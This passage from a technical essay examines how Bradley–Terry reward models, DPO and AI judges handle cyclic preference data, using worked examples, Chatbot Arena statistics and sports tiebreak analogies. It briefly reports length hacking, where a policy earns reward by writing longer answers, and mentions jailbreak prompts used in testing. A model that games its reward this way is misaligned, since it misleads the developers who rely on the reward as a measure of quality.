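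So if no two weights are equal, the wider population has a true order, which single scores describe exactly. The theorem's cycles occur in the majority votes of the m labellers who happen to take part. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, adding labellers makes these cycles disappear, just as in the repetition test. Under the Luce model, the theorem is more relevant to small panels judging many similar answers than to whether reward models can capture human preferences, though Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that they cannot.

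This also explains why the theorem fits a prompt with two to nine answers poorly. As the number of answers between fixed bounds grows, many of them must have nearly equal weights, and near-ties easily produce cycles. A handful of answers can have weights that are far apart. With weights of 9, 3 and 1, the chance that three labellers form a cycle is 0.8%, compared with 5.6% for equal weights. Two answers cannot form a cycle, and four answers contain only four triples, so even with equal weights three labellers form a cycle at most 22% of the time. Cycles are not rare at the upper end of the range, since eight equally weighted answers and three labellers give an average of about three circular triads. But the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives no useful figure for any of these cases. Most preference datasets also lack a panel of people who each rank every answer.

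### Uneven attention across pairs

Annotators may agree on what makes a good answer and still miss it in some comparisons. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the answers are close in quality from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce labels near 50–50. In Xing's model,

log odds = default tendency + attention × difference in quality.

Attention can vary from pair to pair but is never negative. The default tendency covers influences such as the order of presentation or an attractive format.

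The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if attention is the same for every pair and there are no default tendencies, but uneven attention breaks the fit. In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. With moderate attention values, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, but giving each answer a single score can't reproduce all three percentages.

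Uneven attention can create a majority cycle only if annotators also have a default tendency, such as favoring neater layouts, because without one the better answer's win rate never falls below 50%. Suppose A is the best answer and C contains a wrong date. B gives the correct date, so annotators who compare B with C notice the conflict, and B wins 70% of the time. A does not mention the date, so annotators who compare A with C have no prompt to check it, and C wins 55% of the time because of its neater layout. If A also beats B 60% of the time because its explanation is clearer, the three results form the cycle in the standard example.

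The same three percentages can therefore come from consistent annotators who disagree, from one person whose priorities change, or from annotators who overlook a mistake. In the last case there is a true order, and the 55% link is wrong. More labels would confirm the cycle in all three cases. Xing proves that comparison labels alone, however many there are, cannot generally separate quality, attention and default tendencies. However, complete rankings from each annotator would reveal disagreement, and a fact-check of C would show whether annotators still prefer it to A once they know about the date.

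## What a Bradley–Terry reward model does with a cycle

Reward-model training uses only the labels, so it treats the standard example the same way whatever caused the cycle. It also doesn't flag the cycle. One answer usually gets the highest score, and which one depends on how many comparisons each answer won and how often annotators compared each pair.

### Predicted wins equal actual wins

A real reward model computes its scores from text, so training that changes one answer's score can change others too. It is easier to start with the idealised case in which training can set each answer's score independently.

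Take answer A, and let p be the predicted chance that A wins a given comparison. Training adds up the logarithms of the predicted chances of all the labels and looks for the scores that make this sum as large as possible. If A's score rises by a tiny amount, the sum grows by 1 − p times that amount for each comparison A won, and shrinks by p times that amount for each comparison A lost. The total rate of change is

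(number of comparisons A won) − (sum of p over all of A's comparisons).

At the best scores this must be zero, since otherwise a small change to A's score would improve the fit. The same holds for every other answer, so the fitting condition is

actual wins = predicted wins, for each answer.

When a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to a set of chess games, the ratings predict exactly as many wins for each player as that player had in those games. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Zermelo.

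Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 labels. Each answer wins 60 comparisons in one pairing and 40 in the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. Equal scores predict the same totals, so training gives all three answers the same score, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The result would be the same if each win rate in the cycle were 51% or 99%, or if the cycle ran the other way. Reversing one label on each link takes one win from each answer and gives one back, and the fit depends on the labels only through the win totals. Hamilton and colleagues show that this property uniquely identifies the Bradley–Terry model.

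In the standard example the links differ. With 100 labels for each pair, A wins 60 + 45 = 105 comparisons, B wins 40 + 70 = 110 and C wins 30 + 55 = 85. The scores that satisfy the fitting condition are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, if they are set to add up to zero. B comes first, and the predictions are as follows:

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 48.3% |
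| B beats C | 70% | 58.3% |
| C beats A | 55% | 43.3% |

The model's prediction for every link is 11.7 points too low. The errors are equal because the model has to match A's total number of wins. If it predicts too few wins for A against B, it must predict the same number too many for A against C, and the same applies to the others in the loop.

The model agrees with the majority on only one of the three pairs. Its order, B, A, C, matches 51.7% of the labels, while the order A, B, C would match 58.3%. Training fits the scores that make the labels most probable, which need not give the order that matches the most labels. In a cycle, these scores are close together.

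The scores also don't show that there was a cycle. If B had beaten both A and C 55% of the time, and A had beaten C 60% of the time, the annotators would have had a true order, with B first and C last. The win totals would still be 105, 110 and 85, so the scores would be identical.

B's lead over A is narrow, so chance can easily reverse it. With 100 labels per pair, A finishes with more wins than B about a third of the time. Ranking B above A with 95% reliability takes about 1,500 labels per pair, compared with about 270 to establish the 55% link.

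When annotators label each pair only once, a cycle can be fitted with finite scores but a ranking cannot. If the labels form a cycle among A, B and C, each wins one of its two comparisons, and equal scores fit best. If the labels rank A above B and B above C, A wins both of its comparisons, and no finite score predicts two wins out of two. Training then keeps pushing the scores further apart unless it stops early or penalizes large scores. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores: however the entrants are divided into two groups, each group must contain someone who has beaten someone in the other.

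### The Borda count

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by its average share of the vote against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An answer's predicted average share rises with its score, and the fitting condition requires the predicted average to equal the actual one, so the answer with the higher average gets the higher score. In the standard example, the averages are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

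So reward-model training contains a tiebreak rule, the Borda count, even though no developer wrote it as one. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over answers with strong support in a particular comparison. That can be a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but the classic complaint is that it rewards bland answers.

A second complaint is that the result depends on which other answers are present. Suppose the language model produces two nearly identical versions of B. Annotators compare each pair of the four answers equally often and split evenly between the two versions. A now averages (60 + 60 + 45)/3 = 55%, and each version of B averages (40 + 70 + 50)/3 = 53.3%. A moves into first place, although no annotator has changed their mind. Language models often produce several paraphrases of the same answer, so this problem is more likely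 to arise here than in an election.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training has this weakness and proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. In its experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. The fix requires choosing a measure of how similar two answers are, and Halpern and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only relative to that measure.

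Annotators can also gain by misreporting. The standard example can arise from a population in which 30% rank the answers A, B, C. If a third of these people falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's share against C falls from 70% to 60%. The win totals become 105 for A, 100 for B and 95 for C, so their favourite, A, finishes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive in general. An annotator who sees a few random pairs would find it hard to exploit, but a coordinated group might manage it.

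Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and discard the percentages. Halpern and colleagues show that the model then ranks answers by the number of pairs they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In any three-answer cycle each answer wins one pair, so taking the majority vote turns the standard example into an exact tie.

### The comparison schedule as a hidden tiebreak

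A sports round-robin gives every pair the same number of matches, but in preference data some pairs may be compared more often than others. That imbalance can lead a Bradley–Terry model to rank one response first even when the judgments are perfectly symmetrical.

Suppose the balanced 60% cycle instead has 100 labels comparing A with B, 100 comparing B with C and only 10 comparing C with A. A wins 60 + 4 = 64 of its 110 comparisons, B wins 100 of 200 and C wins 46 of 110. The fitted scores for A, B and C are about 0.30, 0 and −0.30. The model predicts that A beats C 65% of the time, although C won 60% of their comparisons. This error adds little to the training loss because only 10 of the 210 labels compare A with C.

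Neglecting a comparison benefits the answer that loses it. B would have come first if annotators had rarely compared A with B instead, and C would have come first if they had rarely compared B with C.

Such a schedule can arise without anyone choosing it. If the language model writes answers like B ten times as often as answers like A or C, and the developer pairs sampled answers at random, the three counts come out in this proportion. Halpern and colleagues state more generally that Bradley–Terry training ranks each answer by its chance of beating an opponent drawn from whatever distribution supplied the comparisons.

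The standard example is just as sensitive. With 100 labels for each of the other two pairs, A overtakes B as soon as the number of labels for C against A drops below 67. If annotators skip a pair altogether, any of the three answers can win:

| Pair left out | Resulting order | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and A | A, B, C | A beats C 78% | 45% |
| A and B | B, C, A | B beats A 74% | 40% |
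| B and C | C, A, B | C beats B 65% | 30% |

In each row the model fits the two pairs it has data for perfectly, so its training error would not reveal that it predicts the third pair wrongly and with high confidence. Football organisers who use goal difference to decide a group publish that rule in advance, but here the outcome depends on how someone happened to sample the data.

### Two conditions for a faithful score

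Papers differ in which of two standards they use for whether scores can represent a set of preferences.

Under the weaker standard, which Liu and colleagues use, a reward model captures the preferences if, in every pair of answers, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. The scores need not predict how large each majority is. Liu and colleagues prove that such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle, assuming no pair is split exactly evenly.

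The stricter standard also requires the right percentages. A Bradley–Terry model can match them only if the log odds around every loop add up to zero, which is Xing's condition. Any data that meet this condition also meet the weaker one, because the log odds around a majority cycle are all positive and cannot add up to zero.

Neither condition determines which order training will produce, and training can get the order wrong even when scores with the right order exist. In Xing's example of uneven attention, A is the best answer and every majority is right, but A wins only 60% of the time against B and against C, while B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, A averages 60% and B averages (40 + 88)/2 = 64%. Training therefore puts B above A and predicts that B wins about 53% of their comparisons. B's advantage comes entirely from its large margin over C, much as a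 football team can top a group on goal difference by beating the weakest team heavily.

Disagreement can create the same pattern even when everyone is paying attention. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins all five votes against green, so its total is seven, compared with six for blue and two for green, and a model trained on these comparisons gives red the highest score.

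| Data, with equal counts | Scores with the right order exist | Scores with the right percentages exist | Training finds the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B 60%, B beats C 60%, A beats C 69% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A beats B 60%, B beats C 60%, A beats C 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A beats B 60%, B beats C 88%, A beats C 60% | Yes | No | No |
| Standard example | No | No | No right order exists |

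The third row affects how to read the impossibility results, because a developer who finds no majority cycles in the data could still end up with a reward model that ranks the second-best answer first.

### The score part and the cyclic part

The Hodge decomposition, a technique from geometry, measures how much of a set of results the scores can express. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced it to ranking problems. It splits the log odds into a score part and a cyclic part. The score part consists of differences between individual scores. The cyclic part is the remainder, and no assignment of scores can reproduce any of it.

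For three answers with equal counts, the calculation takes two steps. First add up the log odds round the loop, which gives 1.453 in the standard example. Then assign a third of that sum, 0.484, to each link as the cyclic part, and subtract it from the link's log odds to get the score part:

| Comparison | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.079 | 0.484 |
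| B over C | 0.847 | 0.363 | 0.484 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.284 | 0.484 |
| Total | 1.453 | 0 | 1.453 |

The score part adds up to zero, as score differences must. It corresponds to scores of about 0.07 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.22 for C. These are close to the trained scores of 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20 because, as Xing proves, Bradley–Terry training approximately keeps the score part and discards the rest when all the win rates are near 50%. The two parts are also perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. By that measure, the cyclic part makes up 76% of the standard example, whereas Xing found only a small cyclic part in real votes on chatbots.

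Xing also derives that, by discarding the cyclic part, the best scores lose about one-eighth of its average square per label relative to the true percentages. In the standard example, this approximation gives 0.042 bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip, and the exact loss is 0.040 bits. The true percentages would improve on guessing 50% every time by only 0.052 bits per label, so the trained scores miss nearly four-fifths of the possible improvement.

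The decomposition also explains the effect of the schedule. When the counts differ, each link absorbs a share of the loop's total log odds in inverse proportion to its number of labels. In the 60% cycle with counts of 100, 100 and 10, the total is 1.22. The pair with 10 labels absorbs about 1.01, ten times as much as either of the others. Its log odds favour C by 0.41, so subtracting 1.01 leaves a gap of 0.61 between the fitted scores in A's favour.

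There can be a third part only when annotators have not compared every pair of answers. It covers loops of four or more answers that cannot be broken down into triangles of compared answers.

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) caution in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that even a perfectly balanced schedule does not guarantee that the trained scores equal the score part. This is because labels record wins and losses, and training matches predicted win rates, not log odds. The difference can change the winner when some results are lopsided. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 98% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, 100 labels per pair give A 120 wins and B 118, so training puts A first. The score part puts B well ahead, because a 98% win rate has very high log odds.

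### From the scores to the policy

The scores matter because of what they do to the language model. If reinforcement learning fully optimises the objective of average score minus β times the drift from the reference model, the result has a simple form, which Raheja and Pochhi give in their survey:

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. When the scores are equal, the exponential factor is the same for every answer and cancels, so the policy keeps the reference model's ratios. If the reference model gave A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, the policy will still do so after training on a balanced cycle. The reference model therefore acts as the last tiebreak, a little like a world ranking in football. Both reflect what happened before the contest, regardless of who beat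 whom in it.

This is arguably a reasonable outcome. Annotators gave no overall reason to favour any of the three answers, and training leaves the mixture alone. But it depends on an exact tie, and small differences in score grow quickly when β is small. If the reference model gives the three answers of the standard example equal probability, the trained policy gives them as follows:

| β | A | B | C |
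|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 79% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99.9% | practically 0% |

At β = 0.05, the policy answers with B about 79% of the time, although raters prefer A to B in 60% of judgments. The trained policy would win only about 53% of comparisons against the reference model's answers, and it would lose 58% against a model that always answered A.

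The hidden tiebreak from an uneven schedule grows in the same way. In the 60% cycle with only 10 labels for C against A, the scores of 0.30, 0 and −0.30 lead at β = 0.05 to a policy that gives A 99.8% of the time, even though the judgments were symmetrical. Without a penalty on drift, the policy would end up always giving the top-scoring answer, however small its lead. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse.

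The reference model can still outweigh the scores. At β = 0.05, B's lead in score multiplies the odds of B over A by about 3.8. If the reference model gave A more than about 3.8 times as often as B, A would still be the more common answer. In practice, training stops before reaching the optimum, so these percentages show the direction and possible size of the effect.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy directly on the labels without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with β × log(policy probability / reference probability) as each answer's score. Given the same labels and complete freedom to adjust every probability, DPO arrives at the same policy as training with a separate reward model. Preserving the cycle requires a model with more than one score per answer or a method that works from the pairwise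 results themselves.

### When answers share a network

So far each answer has had its own adjustable score, but a neural network computes all scores from shared features. Suppose the final layer computes a weighted sum of an answer's features, with trainable weights, and one feature records whether the answer contains a bulleted list. Training then has to match win totals for that feature instead of for each answer. Over all comparisons in which exactly one answer contains a list, the predicted wins of the answers with lists must equal their actual wins.

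Most prompts in a preference dataset have only one labelled pair. The few labels on any one prompt have little influence on the weights, so the score of a new answer depends largely on labels from other prompts. If three answers form a balanced cycle, their own labels don't favour any of them, and their ranking depends on what the network has learned elsewhere.

A slight preference in the rest of the dataset can make the policy strongly favor one answer in the cycle. Suppose answers with lists win 55% of comparisons across the dataset, other things being equal. The reward model then gives lists a weight of about 0.2, which hardly matters when one answer is clearly better. But if only one of the three answers in the cycle contains a list, and they differ in no other feature that carries weight, the policy gives that answer about 97% of the time at β = 0.05 with a uniform reference model.

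Length is the best-known feature of this kind. Raheja and Pochhi attribute length hacking, in which a policy earns reward by writing longer answers, to a biased reward model combined with too weak a penalty on drift. Xing argues that hurried annotators rely on qualities that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, and cites earlier research that found reward models learn to favor length from the labels. None of this work tests what happens to cycles, but it does establish that the weights on such features are not zero, and any nonzero weight is enough to break a tie.

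Xing's analysis also shows that the loop test cannot detect such a bias. If a familiar format adds the same amount to an answer's appeal in every comparison, the log odds still sum to zero around every loop. The scores then fit the labels perfectly but measure format as well as quality.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that labels from one kind of prompt affected a reward model's scores on another. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one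 trained on both. The combined model gave each answer a single score even when the two criteria conflicted, and its input didn't indicate which one applied.

A reward model that scores answers by shared features can contradict a unanimous preference. With a separate score for each answer, an answer that every annotator prefers to another always gets the higher score, because it also does at least as well against every third answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues, who constructed cases in which every annotator prefers one answer but a model with fixed features and trainable weights ranks the other higher. This happens because the weights that best fit the rest of the data reverse that pair. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, and its simplest version assumes that training leaves the features unchanged.

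Richer features let the network tell more answers apart, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that they can also expose cycles in the labels. In their example, three answers form a cycle in which two-thirds of annotators prefer each answer to the next. If the network has only one feature and two of the answers share it, they must get the same score, so the model predicts 50% for a pair that annotators split 67 to 33. A second feature separates the two answers, but the model must then fit all three links of the cycle, which no set of scores can do.

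Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the information lost when the features merge different answers and the inconsistency that remains among the answers the features keep apart. Richer features reduce the lost information but can increase the inconsistency. The researchers measured both on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers, using small off-the-shelf text encoders. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They also prove that training the features and the scores together does not guarantee finding that minimum.

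## How often cycles appear in preference data

How much harm single scores do in practice depends on how common cycles are. Most preference datasets can't show this because they are designed in a way that means cycles can't appear in them.

### Datasets that cannot show a cycle

A cycle needs a closed loop of comparisons. If annotators compare n answers in m different pairs, and the pairs connect all the answers, then

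independent loops = m − (n − 1).

Two answers form one pair and no loop. Comparing one answer with each of three others gives three pairs, which also form no loop. Comparing all six pairs among four answers gives three independent loops. When the compared pairs form no loop, scores can reproduce any results exactly. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* proves that its test statistic is always zero in this case, however many labels each pair has.

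Many datasets contain one pair of answers per prompt. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Nvidia released in 2025, has more than 40,000 samples, each with a prompt and two answers. Several people judge each pair, which makes the result more reliable, but two answers cannot form a cycle. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, pairs one chosen answer with one rejected answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt and choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots.

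Some older datasets have more answers per prompt, but annotators had to put them in order. For InstructGPT (2022), annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and 28 independent loops, but no single ranking can contain a cycle. An annotator who would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons has to give up one of those preferences to rank them. A majority cycle could still appear if several people ranked the same answers, as in Condorcet's example.

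Preference pairs derived from numerical ratings cannot form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. UltraFeedback, from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 rated on numerical scales. Developers turn the ratings into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as the winner. Averaging over several raters does not create a cycle either. If Condorcet's three voters gave three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third, every candidate would average two points, and the cycle would become a tie.

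### Human votes on chatbots

Loops do appear when researchers pool votes from many prompts and compare chatbots instead of individual answers. Xing did this with 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, excluding ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes covering 32 chatbots and 74 of the 496 possible pairs. By the formula above, these pairs contain 74 − 31 = 43 independent loops.

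The cyclic part, which no assignment of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the squared log odds. Noise alone creates some of this. Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and used it to simulate 2,000 new sets of votes, in which the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in 20. The chance of noise alone producing a cyclic part of at least 4.2% was 0.8%.

The effect is small. Relative to the observed win rates, the best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, and most of that is noise. Xing's measure of misfit, the likelihood-ratio statistic, was 70.6, and chance alone would contribute about one for each of the 43 loops. The corrected loss is therefore

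(70.6 − 43) / (2 × 15,001 × ln 2) ≈ 0.0013 bits per vote.

A loss of 0.0013 bits means that a typical pair's win rate differs by about two percentage points from the scores' prediction. A cyclic part of that size can create a majority cycle only among chatbots that are almost evenly matched. The standard example loses 0.040 bits, about 30 times as much.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the p-value suggests. The effect remained significant when Xing required 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But counting each tie as half a win for both sides raised the p-value to 0.06, and also including rarely compared pairs made the result clearly insignificant.

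Xing's simulation also treats the votes on each pair as independent. In *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, Luo and Liu (2026) simulated equally good entrants with nine votes per pair and a correlation of 0.1 between votes on the same pair. A standard test of whether the entrants' Bradley–Terry scores differ then raised a false alarm in 59% of runs instead of 5%. Xing used a different test, but both tests assume independent votes when calculating the effect of chance. Xing's pairs averaged about 200 votes each, so a correlation of only about 0.003 would explain the whole excess. That could happen if, for instance, the website matched two chatbots mainly during a week when many visitors were asking about the same topic.

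Even if the excess is real, it does not show that people's preferences between answers to any one prompt are cyclic. If a third of prompts favoured each of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, the pooled votes would form a cycle even though no single prompt did. Pooling can also hide cycles, because loops that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out. Xing's estimates by topic are consistent with some effect of the prompt. The cyclic part was 8.1% for coding (4.5% expected from noise) and 4.1% for creative writing (2.9% expected), with no excess for mathematics. However, each topic had too few votes for a strong test, and even the coding result was not significant (p = 0.088).

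Luo and Liu tested whether Chatbot Arena votes fit a ranking better than random results would. They used 22,998 votes on 20 chatbots in 20 languages. For eight chatbots from the LLaMA family, a single set of scores accounted for 79.8% of the variation, compared with 26.4% expected if the direction of each result were random. The remaining 20.2% includes noise and differences between languages as well as cycles. Across the languages and four families of chatbots, 13 of 24 tests detected a ranking. The other 11 were inconclusive, because a test with few votes can easily miss one.

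Scores therefore describe these votes fairly well, but a small error can still decide first place. Luo and Liu found that removing 139 of the 20,670 English judgments (0.67%) moved first place from GPT-4 to Claude Instant. When two entrants are that close, a cyclic part of two percentage points could matter as much as the difference in their scores.

### AI judges

AI judges make it cheap to compare every pair of answers to the same prompt, which allows the direct counts of cycles that are missing for human judges. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B write ten answers to each problem and asked several AI judges to compare them. With GPT-4o as the judge, the ten answers contained at least one cycle for 64% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 38% of those in MATH, a set of competition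 math problems.

These figures look high partly because ten answers contain 120 triples, and a problem counts as having a cycle if even one triple is cyclic. If each affected HumanEval problem had only one cyclic triple, about 0.5% of all triples would be cyclic. A judge that guessed would almost always produce a cycle among ten answers, so GPT-4o was far more consistent than a guessing judge. The published rates do not include the number of cycles per problem, which would be a more informative measure of the judge's consistency.

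Many of the cycles may come from comparing answers of equal quality. Several of the ten programs can be correct, and a judge forced to choose between two correct programs may choose at random. If it chose at random between any two of four equally good programs and judged every other pair perfectly, it would still produce a cycle 62.5% of the time, almost exactly the HumanEval figure. Hu and colleagues also attribute most of the cycles to noise, because removing the cycles led to better choices of answer.

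Cycles can affect results even when nobody looks for them. Many evaluations save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline instead of playing a full round-robin. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that AI judges' preferences are intransitive and that the resulting rankings depend on the baseline. The standard example shows how far this can go. If A, B and C are three models, each choice of baseline produces a different winner:

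| Baseline | Win rates against the baseline | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 55%, A 50%, B 40% | C, A, B |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 30% | A, B, C |
| C | B 70%, C 50%, A 45% | B, C, A |

The 50% entries are for the baseline against itself. Comparisons with a single baseline form no loops, so an evaluator could not see the cycle from any one row.

Repeating the comparisons shows whether an AI judge's inconsistencies are more than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models (ones anyone can download) compare every pair from sets of 50 items. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the longer-lived isotope. The researchers presented each pair several times in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

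The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Every model that compares fixed scores plus independent random noise meets this condition, including the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers ranked the items in each triple by average win rate and measured how far the top item's win rate against the bottom item fell below the required level. They then compared the average shortfall with the shortfall in simulated choices from a single noisy ordering. In nearly every combination of model and task, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain. It remained significant when they fixed the wording and the order of presentation, so variation in these does not account for it.

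However, a shortfall can occur without a cycle. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, the shortfall is ten percentage points, although the majority choices form a ranking. The measure can also miss a majority cycle that runs in the direction of the standard example, which, taken alone, has no shortfall. Its order by average win rate is B, A, C, and B's 70% against C is higher than both B's 40% against A and A's 45% against C. A second measure in the paper, based on multiplying the win rates around each loop, also exceeded the noise level, which makes it more likely that some of the inconsistency is cyclic. One clear cycle came from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

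Newer models were often, but not always, more consistent. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess shortfall than Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B had an excess shortfall of only 0.02 percentage points on city populations, but 8.6 points on the moral dilemmas, more than twice that of the older Qwen 2.5 14B. All seven models are much smaller than the leading ones, so these results may not apply to the judges that large developers use.

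The items in the two factual tasks have a true order, so any inconsistency in a model's choices about city populations must come from its own errors. Chawla and colleagues traced some of it to particular cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture of several rankings, some of which placed Denver third among the 50 cities while another placed it 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% overall. Even persistent inconsistency in an AI judge's labels therefore does not prove that the answers lack a true order.

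Chawla and colleagues fitted the same kind of mixture to people's choices in the moral dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represented a preference for protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represented a preference for protecting people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Such disagreement can lead to Condorcet's paradox, but not when one ranking has more than half the weight and people apply their rankings without error.

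### What a test for cycles needs

The stronger alternative to counting circular triads, from *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, fits scores to all the results and adds up the squared differences between each pair's average result and the prediction, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. It uses graded results, such as winning margins. In one simulation, 30 items met ten times per pair, which makes 4,350 comparisons, and the researchers added a cyclic pattern to two triples. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tests detected it this often:

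| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Count of circular triads | 8% |
| Count of triads whose margins do not add up to zero | 50% |
| Squared differences over all pairs | 82% |

Weaker cycles are much harder to detect. With three cyclic triples at half the strength, the best of these tests succeeded only 37% of the time. An uneven comparison schedule also makes detection harder. When a few pairs had 10 to 20 comparisons and the rest averaged two or three, the test found a half-strength cycle among the well-covered pairs only 11% of the time. Restricting the test to those pairs raised the rate to 68%, so using all of an uneven dataset can hide a cycle.

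With only one label per pair, this method cannot distinguish noise from a cyclic part unless the researcher already knows the amount of noise or which few items are likely to be involved. Binary labels are also a difficulty. The paper sketches a version for the Bradley–Terry model but leaves a fully satisfactory one to future work. Some annotation interfaces record grades, which could serve as margins if developers kept them.

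Single labels can show whether annotators are doing better than guessing. One consistent triple is weak evidence, since guessing produces one 75% of the time. Luo and Liu calculate that, for triples that share one item, even ten consistent triples in a row fall just short of ruling out guessing at the 5% level, since 0.75¹⁰ is 5.6%. Eleven are enough, at 4.2%. This would show that the labels reflect some ranking, but not that scores capture everything about the preferences.

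Sport has much better data for such tests than preference labelling does. The test found significant departures from single scores in all nine National Basketball Association seasons examined, though only barely in 2023–24 (p = 0.045). The teams in cycles changed a lot between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. Lasting differences in playing style would probably produce more stability than that. The model also omits home advantage and injuries, which may explain some of the misfit.

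### Almost certain but small

The small effect in Chatbot Arena votes is compatible with the theorem by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. The theorem is about whether there is at least one cycle, while Xing measured the average size of the cyclic part. Thirty-two chatbots form 4,960 triples. If each triple had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being cyclic, there would be a 99% chance of at least one cycle. Similarly, the AI judges produced cycles on most HumanEval problems, but possibly in very few triples.

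The theorem does not explain Xing's result either, because it assumes a Luce model, which has no cyclic part without noise. Any cyclic part larger than noise would produce must come from something else, such as groups of voters with different tastes, a changing mix of prompts or uneven attention.

For a reward model, the strength of cycles matters more than whether any exist. If every link in a cycle is 51%, the policy can settle on any of the three answers and lose to the strongest rival only 51% of the time. Xing's average suggests that most of the cyclic part is similarly harmless, but a few strong cycles could produce the same average. If one comparison in 30 belonged to a loop like the standard example and the rest fitted the scores perfectly, the average loss would also be 0.0013 bits.

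To settle this, many people would have to compare every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt, and none of the human datasets above has that design. The votes that accompany MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark from 2023, come closer. Experts cast about 3,300 votes on the answers of six chatbots to 80 questions. Those answers form 1,200 pairs, so each pair received fewer than three votes on average, too few to establish a cycle on any one question.

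A better study would need only about twice as many labels as the votes Xing analysed. A hundred prompts with three answers each and 101 labels per pair would take 30,300 labels. With 101 labels per pair, the study would detect a cycle like the standard example 83% of the time. To rule out near-ties, the researchers would have to repeat the comparisons on any prompt where a majority was close to 50%.

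## Sports tiebreak rules applied to preference data

If repeated labelling confirms that three answers form a majority cycle, a developer who needs to rank them could use a sports tiebreak rule. Head-to-head results can't break the tie because they created the cycle, but the other rules all have counterparts in preference data.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for training on preferences already defines a collective decision rule, so keeping the standard training procedure is also a choice of rule. When each pair is compared equally often, standard training ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, which puts B first in the standard example. A tiebreak rule borrowed from sports has to improve on that ranking.

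### Graded preferences

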